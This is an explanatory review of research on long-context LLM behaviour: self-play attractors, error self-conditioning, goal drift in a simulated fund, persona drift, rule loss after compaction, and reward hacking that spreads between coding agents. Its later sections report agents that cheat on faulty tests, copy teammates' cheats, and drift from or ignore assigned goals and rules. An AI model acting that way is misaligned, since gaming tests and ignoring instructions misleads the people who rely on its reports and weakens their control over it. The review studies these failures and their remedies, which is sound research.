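The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign that a model's basin is separate from its neighbours. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average in the numerator always splits into two parts:

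average of ‖*a* − *b*‖² = *W* + average of ‖*b* − *μ*‖²

Dividing by *W* gives a score of at least 1. If two models' final messages had exactly the same positions, the score would be 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2: Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of them, Gemini Flash's final messages were on average closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own were. This can happen when one model's final messages form a tight cluster and another's are scattered widely around it. The models may therefore still be distinguishable, but the scores are not evidence that every model has a separate basin.

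A second measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and compares each end point's distance from others in its own group with its distance from those in the nearest other group. Grouping by model gave 0.066, which is far too consistent to be chance but shows that the groups overlap heavily. Grouping by topic gave −0.03. Ko and Geiping conclude that the end points cluster by model, not topic, although subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences that could have grouped them by topic.

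An attractor should also bring different starting points closer together. For Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, messages on the 20 topics were less spread out at the last turn than at the first. For the other five models, they were more spread out. The spread grew by a factor of 2.6 for Opus 4.5, although its debates ran for only ten turns. By this measure, most of the models did not converge on one state from different starting topics.

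Repeated runs give better evidence for the basins. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the self-play debates with three random seeds, which change the software's random choices of tokens, and the conversations returned to similar regions. When they replaced the two opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role, the models still separated from the same opening message, so the assigned sides can't fully explain the separation. The results were broadly similar when they used a different program to convert messages into numbers.

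### Which model changes the other

When two different models debated each other, they usually ended closer together than when each debated its own copy. The distance between them shrank by 23.6% on average. It shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

Ko and Geiping measured how far each model had moved towards its partner. Let *a* and *b* be the final messages that models A and B write on a topic in self-play, and let *m* be A's final message on that topic when its partner is B. The pull on A is:

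*α* = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / ‖*b* − *a*‖²

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it counts only movement along the line from *a* to *b*. A value of 0 means A ended level with its own self-play position, and 1 means it moved all the way to B's. The pull was weakest on Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.27, and strongest on GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its result is weak evidence of how it would respond to other models.

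In every pairing, Haiku moved its partner more than its partner moved it, though its lead over Qwen 3.5 was within the margin of error. Chance inflates *α* somewhat. If A's self-play debate happens to end somewhere unusual, the resulting error in *a* appears in both brackets, and *α* tends to be positive even if B had no effect.

The content of the messages is independent evidence that the models influence each other. Ko and Geiping had another model score each message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did (0.33, against 0.12 for the next highest), and its partners began to do the same. Haiku 4.5 also mostly discussed the conversation in Anthropic's open-ended test, which is a very different setting. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5.

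Across all the debates, opponents became friendlier. Agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while rebuttals fell from 16% of the content to 6%. This happened even though the agents had anchors, in the form of fixed system prompts that told them to hold opposing views.

### Why conversations end where they do

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander compares the spiritual conversations to games of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, which usually end in caricature. As Ko and Geiping summarise his explanation, each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and these small increases compound.

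Compounding could work in two ways, which make different predictions. Let *x*ₜ be the warmth of the message at turn *t*, with 0 as neutral and negative numbers as hostile, and suppose that:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *gx*ₜ + *k*

Here *g* is how strongly a reply reflects the previous message, and *k* is the warmth the model adds regardless of what it has read. Suppose *k* is 0.1. If *g* is 1.05, each reply exaggerates the last one, and a conversation that starts neutral reaches 6.6 after 30 turns. The copies exaggerate hostility too, so a conversation that starts at −3 falls to −6.3. If *g* is 0.9, each reply is slightly milder than the last one, and every conversation approaches an attractor at *k*/(1 − *g*), which is 1 here, just as with the line Perez and colleagues fitted to their text chains. After 30 turns, the neutral conversation reaches 0.96 and the hostile one 0.83.

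The adversarial conversations that still ended in bliss fit the second version better. So do the opinions Ko and Geiping recorded by giving each agent a questionnaire after every turn. When the agents had no assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements and did not become steadily more extreme. In this version, small leanings add up but don't grow without limit, and the end point depends on the model's own leaning, much as the end point of a chain of Bayesian learners depends on their prior.

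Many conversations between copies faded into single symbols or blank space, which is hard to explain if the copies keep intensifying each other's messages. A self-reinforcing loop should produce longer and more emphatic messages until it reaches some limit, as in the conversation with 2,725 spirals. The copies may instead have been amplifying a meditative tone, with silence as its extreme form. This could explain Opus 4's silences, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.6's conversations also ended in single emoji, since that model rarely talked about consciousness.

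A simpler explanation for the fading is that the copies ran out of things to say and had no way to leave. When Opus 4 could end the conversation, it left at the point where people would normally say goodbye. Otherwise, it had to write something at every turn, and a blank message or a single symbol is about the least it could write. Mythos Preview spent many of its last turns discussing this problem.

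Anthropic observed the same fading without a second copy of the model. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", its replies were puzzled for about seven turns. It then began producing its own entertainment, often an epic story that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Both the escalation and the fading can therefore occur without a partner that matches the enthusiasm of the model's replies.

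In Ko and Geiping's debates, the vocabulary narrowed and consecutive messages shared more wording, as we would expect if the models were running out of material. But the messages did not become more alike in meaning, and they kept moving away from the original topic. So the models were repeating words more than ideas, at least over 20 turns. Running out of material also can't explain why the copies of Opus 4 began by discussing consciousness, when they still had plenty to talk about.

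The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for that beginning. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, the training that turns a language model into an assistant never fully defines the assistant's character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Without a person's request to work on, two assistants have little to discuss except what they are, and their training data contains a great deal of writing about AI and consciousness.

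This explanation fits the lower rate of bliss in Opus 4's task-based tests and Mythos Preview, which still mostly discussed its own experience after the bliss had gone. It is less helpful for explaining why the conversations end blissfully. An undefined character could just as easily become frightened, hostile or bored, so something else has to account for the warmth.

The philosopher Robert Long points to the traits that Anthropic trained into Claude, including its interest in philosophy. Opus 4's conversations were uniformly warm, curious and enthusiastic, as a developer would want an assistant to be. Two agents with these traits could reach spiritual bliss without being trained for it, by agreeing with and building on everything the other wrote.

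The comparison between generations is the best evidence that training determines how the conversations end. The models differed mainly in their training. Anthropic gave them all the same number of turns and similar opening instructions, with no task and no human partner. Those shared conditions can explain why so many conversations lost direction, but not why Opus 4.1 ended in cosmic symbols and Mythos Preview in a discussion of how to stop.

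The comparison doesn't show which part of training made the difference, because each generation had both new data and new methods for shaping the assistant's character. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it tried to remove the blissful ending. To test Long's explanation, a developer could train two versions of one model that differ only in their interest in philosophy and let each talk to a copy of itself.

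The explanations work best together. Without a task, the copies talk about themselves. Their trained traits and repeated agreement set the tone of the conversation, and the requirement to keep writing leads to the repetition and silence at the end.

### What a shared topic or style says about values

A model's favourite topic is weak evidence of its priorities, as is the tone of the text chains. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences between its models are personalities or only trained habits of style.

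When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of the blissful conversations, it praised them for containing things it valued, such as creativity and connection, and concluded that such interactions should continue. Yet the copies that could leave a conversation did so before reaching that state. This is evidence against the idea that the copies were steering towards bliss because they valued it. It doesn't prove that they disliked bliss, since they may not have foreseen what would come next.

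Opus 4's statements about itself also depended heavily on context. The research group Eleos AI interviewed the model for Anthropic and found that simple prompt changes could lead it to insist that it was a person or to largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Thirty turns of enthusiastic agreement from a copy influence a model much more than a change in one prompt, so a statement late in such a conversation is poor evidence of what the model would say elsewhere.

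The task-based tests are more clearly relevant to an agent's goals. In the 13% of interactions that reached spiritual bliss, the model could end up writing verse instead of finishing the work it had started. Abandoning a task this way is goal drift, whatever the model values. It did no harm when the task was planning a criminal network, but it would be harmful if an agent were doing useful work.

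Ko and Geiping's questionnaires come closest to measuring stated values, and the agents' answers did not always shift with the style of their messages. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers in mixed debates, whichever side they had started on, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok agents on opposite sides came to write similarly, but their stated positions stayed apart.

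## How earlier mistakes in the context cause further mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used simple sums to study self-conditioning, which is how a model's earlier outputs in its context affect its next output. Unlike turns in a conversation about consciousness, sums have right answers, so a researcher can see exactly when a model starts to make mistakes.

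Each model received a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −64, the right reply was −7. The model did not have to plan, because the user chose the words, or rely on knowledge from training, because the list stayed in the context. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

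Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

### Planting mistakes in the record

As a run gets longer, its context grows and contains more mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The amount of text hardly differed between conditions.

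The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply was correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. It fell further when more of the earlier replies were wrong. Three larger models, Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier reply was correct, but their accuracy also dropped steadily as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at continuing a text in the way it has been going, and the most natural way to continue a text full of mistakes is with another mistake.

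*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives comparable figures for newer models in ordinary conversations. In one type of test, 17 models scored an average of 61.3 when the conversation contained their own earlier replies. They scored 75.4 when it contained GPT-5.5's replies instead, and 75.1 when it contained only the user's messages. Length can't explain the low score, because GPT-5.5's replies also made the conversation longer. But in a test of memory for minor details, the models scored higher with their own replies (44.3) than with only the user's messages (41.2).

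### Reasoning, checking and voting

Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier mistakes from causing further ones in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deleted their old reasoning from the context, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

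Reasoning doesn't always protect models from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems, each with a wrong attempt, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem themselves. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% and that of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 59% to 21%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Telling the open models that the attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the wrong attempt in structure. A model can easily ignore an old total if it can add everything up again, but it has to read a faulty argument closely in order to check it.

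Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Majority voting, where the software samples several replies and keeps the most common one, brought only a small gain for Gemma 3 12B. By contrast, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by voting on every move. Each model call saw only what it needed for one move, and the software sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

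1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each sample is right with probability *p* = 0.99 and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, voting picks the wrong answer about once in 100 million moves. With *p* = 0.4, the same rule picks the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. So voting removes independent errors, but it can strengthen an error that has become the most likely answer because the samples share the same record.

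Training can help too. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes, and these models did 43% to 60% better in misleading contexts than models trained the usual way.

### Dropping old turns

The simplest remedy that Sinha and colleagues tried was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with shorter windows. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has the same property because the position of the disks determines the next move.

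A window of recent steps doesn't help if the next step depends on something the software has already dropped. For example, a bookkeeping agent with a ten-step window can't tell that a new invoice duplicates one from 150 steps ago. A window removes the pattern of past mistakes, but it doesn't correct a wrong total, because the latest total still passes to the next turn with any error it contains.

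### A hundred steps with and without self-conditioning

Suppose an agent starts by making a mistake on 1% of steps. If old mistakes have no effect, the rate stays there. Now suppose instead that each mistake in the record adds two percentage points to the rate at every later step. If *m*ₜ is the average number of mistakes after *t* steps, then:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + 0.01 + 0.02*m*ₜ, which gives *m*ₜ = 0.5 × (1.02ᵗ − 1)

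| Steps | Runs without any mistake | Average mistakes, constant rate | Average mistakes, rising rate | Average mistakes, rising rate with a ten-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.23 |

By step 100, the average error rate has risen from 1% to 7.1%. The rate only rises after a first mistake, so the share of runs without mistakes is the same in all three cases (37%). The other 63% of runs average 4.9 mistakes each when the rate rises and 1.6 when it stays constant.

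If an agent sees only its last ten steps, and each visible mistake raises the chance of a new one by 2 percentage points at each step, then each mistake causes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 further mistakes on average. Those cause 0.04 more, and so on, so the mistake rate levels off at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times its original value. If the agent could see its last fifty steps, each mistake would cause one more on average, and the rate would keep rising.

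Self-conditioning can't explain why half of Qwen3-32B's runs in the original experiment had made a mistake by turn 15, because the record contains no mistakes before a run's first one. Part of the reason may be that the first turn is unusually easy. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number, and accuracy on that turn overstates how well it can look up a number and add it to the total in the same turn.

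### Recognising, processing and counting

Keeping a running total also takes several skills, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which one fails. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three of them separately in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B (without reasoning) received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

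Only one of the three skills clearly got worse over 20 runs. The risk of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Accuracy in copying and adding stayed roughly stable, though the data can't rule out a doubling of errors. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result.

Most of the late failures to recognise duplicates seem to have little to do with earlier mistakes. The model missed no more repeats from 5 or 40 steps back in the second half than in the first, but it missed many from 150 steps back. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, against once in the first. The risk of a mistake still rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free record, although this left just five mistakes in the second half on each machine. So accuracy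 can fall late in a run because the task by then requires a longer memory, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

Serval also planted a single mistake by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies. About twenty steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had kept adding one correctly, so every later step would count as right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. An agent can therefore keep using a wrong fact, such as a wrong deadline it wrote down earlier, without becoming more error-prone, so experiments have to measure carried-over mistakes and the rate of new ones separately.

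When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A block of irrelevant text before each message made the count fail in every 400-step run. In shorter runs with that block, the count failed in 15 of 20 without the reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable, with only 4 of 15 runs staying correct to the end. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every step, all eight runs on the main machine made a duplicate mistake within 25 steps. This was one small model on one artificial task, but it suggests that an agent's software should restate important facts from a source outside the agent's own record.

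### Mistakes in real agents' work

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label the steps of more than 2,000 agent runs as right or wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If only the previous step affected the chance of a mistake, a 100-step software run would contain 4.8 wrong steps on average, compared with 3.0 if earlier mistakes had no effect. A computer-use run of the same length would contain 11.1 instead of 5.3. Under this assumption, the error rate levels off within a few steps, whereas in the rising-rate calculation it keeps climbing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third,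 which fits a continuing rise in the error rate better, unless the later steps were harder.

These figures exaggerate the effect of reading old mistakes. Hard tasks produce more wrong steps both before and after any given point. A wrong step can also do damage, such as deleting a file, that makes the next step harder for any agent. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controlled for task difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that successful runs don't usually make, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be another such call. This is better evidence, but an agent that takes an unusual route may need several unusual tool calls in a row without making any mistake.

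Whether a mistake keeps spreading depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. Feedback helps only if agents act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

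### The record as evidence about its writer

Self-conditioning resembles iterated learning if the model uses its record as evidence about what kind of agent is writing. Suppose a model starts with an estimated mistake rate of 1%, and this estimate carries as much weight as 100 observations. By the urn formula, the estimate would fall to 0.5% after 100 correct replies. It would instead rise to 13% if 25 of those replies were wrong, and to just over 50% if all were wrong. The results with planted mistakes go in the same direction.

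*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found a similar influence between answers to different questions. Armstrong fixed a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" as yes or no, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. In all 22 models, the effect depended mostly on one pattern of internal activity shared across topics. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. But in one model, changing only the system prompt reversed how later processing used the pattern, which is hard to explain if the model weighs evidence by a fixed rule.

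The theory also predicts that a Bayesian model's average error rate over many runs would stay at 1%, as in the urn, even if some runs locked in a higher rate. These experiments don't show this. A rising average needs another cause, such as a longer context or a tendency to give mistakes too much weight.

The end point differs too. These models start out giving the right answer almost every time, so returning to their prior would mean recovering from planted mistakes. Instead, they fail more and more often, which no part of their training favoured. These experiments therefore show that a model's record of its own answers can change its behaviour, but they don't support the prediction that the behaviour converges on the model's prior. Arithmetic mistakes can also be corrected by checking them against the right answer. An agent that picks up a goal or priority from its context may get no such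 correction, because a change such as a slight loss of candour doesn't cause any test to fail.

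## How agents drift from an assigned goal during long tasks

It is hard to measure whether an agent keeps to its goal, because most tasks allow many reasonable actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, solved this problem with a simulated hedge fund in which two goals require opposite purchases. The agent manages the fund, and its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions, and then buys and sells. In a typical quarter, the polluting companies grow by 8% to 11% and the clean ones by less than 2%.

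Messages in the simulation give the agent reasons to pursue the other goal but never tell it to switch. An agent told to cut emissions might read that a rival fund dropped its environmental rules and did better, or get an email from a pension fund that needs a 7% return to pay its members. Employees also distract it with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, news articles praise the new strategy.

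The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which the same model has the same goal and no such messages. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, then:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(under pressure)

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero, which slightly inflates the averages. If pressure had no effect, but chance moved half the runs up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1, the average score would be 0.05 instead of 0. A second score measures inaction as the share of the portfolio left in stocks that the agent should have sold.

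Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The agents drifted in both directions, but further towards low emissions. Adding two sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other removed most of the drift.

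That stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In this version, the agent first had to maximise profits until the firm managed $5 billion, and then minimise emissions. The software set the quarter in which the firm reached this sum, but the agent had to notice it. Longer first phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, some with first phases of 64 quarters. The agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that went against their goal.

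### Evidence for pattern-matching

To find out why a longer first phase increases drift, Arike and colleagues replaced it with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most drift scores fell well below their original level, so distance from the system prompt explains little. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. The agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to do so again. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they match the patterns in their context.

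In other runs, each model continued from the other model's record of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after its own first phase, but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's.

The evidence for pattern-matching is only suggestive, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the correlations and most of the differences between the swapped records were not statistically significant. The meaningless replies are also a poor test of goals, because an agent that copies them makes no purchases and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

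### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used ten seeds, each with its own stocks and messages. Their score depends only on what the agent holds at the time, so an agent can recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

A portfolio with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.2. Under pressure to cut emissions instead of maximising profits, every model except GPT-4o mini scored at or near zero for all 30 quarters.

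Many of these models did drift when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another record might have produced a different ranking.

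Some of what looks like drift is confusion about the instructions. Menon and colleagues added a line to the system prompt saying that the whole budget, including money already invested, should serve the goal. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only with that line. The line made little difference for the other models.

Menon and colleagues then tried a different task with five seeds, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue. Messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered easily after inheriting GPT-4o mini's record, and only Qwen3-235B continued to drift notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. However, the standard Gemini model and the reasoning version of Claude drifted in this task even without an inherited record. These two models may have been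 reluctant to pursue the goal itself because it put insurance before medical need.

### Continuing one's own record under a new goal

An agent that runs for weeks mostly reads its own record, not a weaker model's. Menon and colleagues suspected that reading its own record could make an agent drift more, because earlier research suggests that models can recognise their own text and prefer it. In their goal-reversal test, each model managed the fund for 15 quarters with the goal of maximising profits. The software then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and the same model continued for ten more quarters with its full record in context. Throughout the run, the model received pressure messages containing arguments against its current goal.

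A run counted as a switch if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten quarters. To reach that level, an agent had to sell nearly everything it bought earlier as well as spend new money correctly. If it only spent new money correctly, with equal quarterly budgets and no growth, clean stocks would make up 1/16 of its portfolio after one quarter and 10/25 after ten, for an average of 25%. In practice, almost every run followed one goal completely, so partial switches don't explain the failures.

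The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. In one transcript, Claude ranked the stocks by growth and bought more of the two fastest growers, both oil companies. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it noticed the conflict immediately: "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

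| Model | After taking over GPT-4o mini's drifting record | With its own record and a new goal | When a user's message contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Recover | Switch | Always follow the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Switches | Usually follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Recovers unreliably | Switches | Usually follows the user |
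| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recovers unreliably | Keeps the old goal | Usually follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Recovers unreliably | Usually switches | Follows the system prompt more often |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Often follows the system prompt |

These results don't show that models stick to their own records more than to other models' records. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily abandoned its own record but adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. The two tests are also hard to compare because GPT-4o mini's record was twice as long and already contained purchases that broke the current instructions. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the results either, since Qwen3-235B followed the prompt fairly well when a user contradicted it.

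The all-or-nothing runs look more like the anchored agent that always adopts the likelier leaning than like the urn model. An instruction has either almost no effect on such an agent or a very large one. If an agent followed the urn model, with the new instruction counting as *N* observations against 15 quarters of buying for profit, it would buy clean stocks with probability *N*/(*N* + 15), and its portfolios would often be mixed. Reasoning may have switched Claude from one leaning to the other by making it reread the instruction before it acted.

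But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the record. In the last ten quarters, the agents also received pressure messages in favour of profit, so an agent that kept buying oil stocks may have been influenced by its record, the messages or both. A preference for profit would produce the same result, although the older models in Arike and colleagues' experiment drifted further towards low emissions. Running the test without messages, and again with the two goals in the opposite order, would help separate these explanations.

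### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Real work rarely includes a secretly rewritten system prompt. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift, a change in how an assistant presents itself. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors who used Claude Code or Codex, mostly for software work. To leave each session undisturbed, they copied the context at chosen points, asked the assistant an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy.

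Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3. It gave high scores to answers that disclaim any preference, as assistants often do, and low scores to answers that state one, such as picking Python because "the feedback loop is instant". The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after a real session of the same length.

On one very long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. All 23 read the same record, written by a Claude model, so the experiment doesn't show how each would drift on its own. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165. Judges from five model families disagreed even about whether it was positive, but they agreed more on which models drifted most. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, near zero for GPT-6, and in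 between for Claude Fable 5.1.

This drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly. Unrelated sessions, and real sessions in shuffled order, had a similar effect. So the models seem to answer more personally after reading any long stretch of real work.

That may be why compaction made no reliable difference, since a summary of coding work still reads like coding work. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, well within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as negligible. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style, but it stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to giving it the highest-scoring answer. Naming a favourite language also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's priorities have changed.

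### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction matters much more for rules that exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in context, no agent broke it. After the conversation was compacted once into a very short summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. Among five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary omitted it.

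How often agents broke rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted. Three agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them.

Violations of company-specific rules rose the most, from 0% to 50%. For norms that models also learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only six percentage points. In terms of the earlier formula, deleting the anchor *a* moves the agent from *p*(*h* | *a*) back towards *p*(*h*), the model's own defaults. A single lossy summary is enough to cause this, without repeated rereading. Chen's software prevented it simply by copying the rule back into the context after each compaction, which reduced violations to zero. Rules in the system prompt did not need this protection, because the software did not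 summarise them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also read each other's records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so honest code failed it. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. Vaid counted such code as cheating. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

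Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that agents partly treated the label as permission, but most copied the cheat even without it. They also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

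Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied their own. In this setting, agents did not favour their own past work over another agent's, although seeing it still had a large effect on what they did.

Agents continued to cheat more often on new problems while the earlier record stayed in the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect carried over through these notes.

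Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Results differed just as sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

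Such differences don't follow company lines. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%. Hu and colleagues also ran transmission chains in which each agent saw only programs that the previous agent had written and that had passed the tests. They showed that when cheats are rare, their share is multiplied at each step by roughly:

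*R* = *kθ* / *u*

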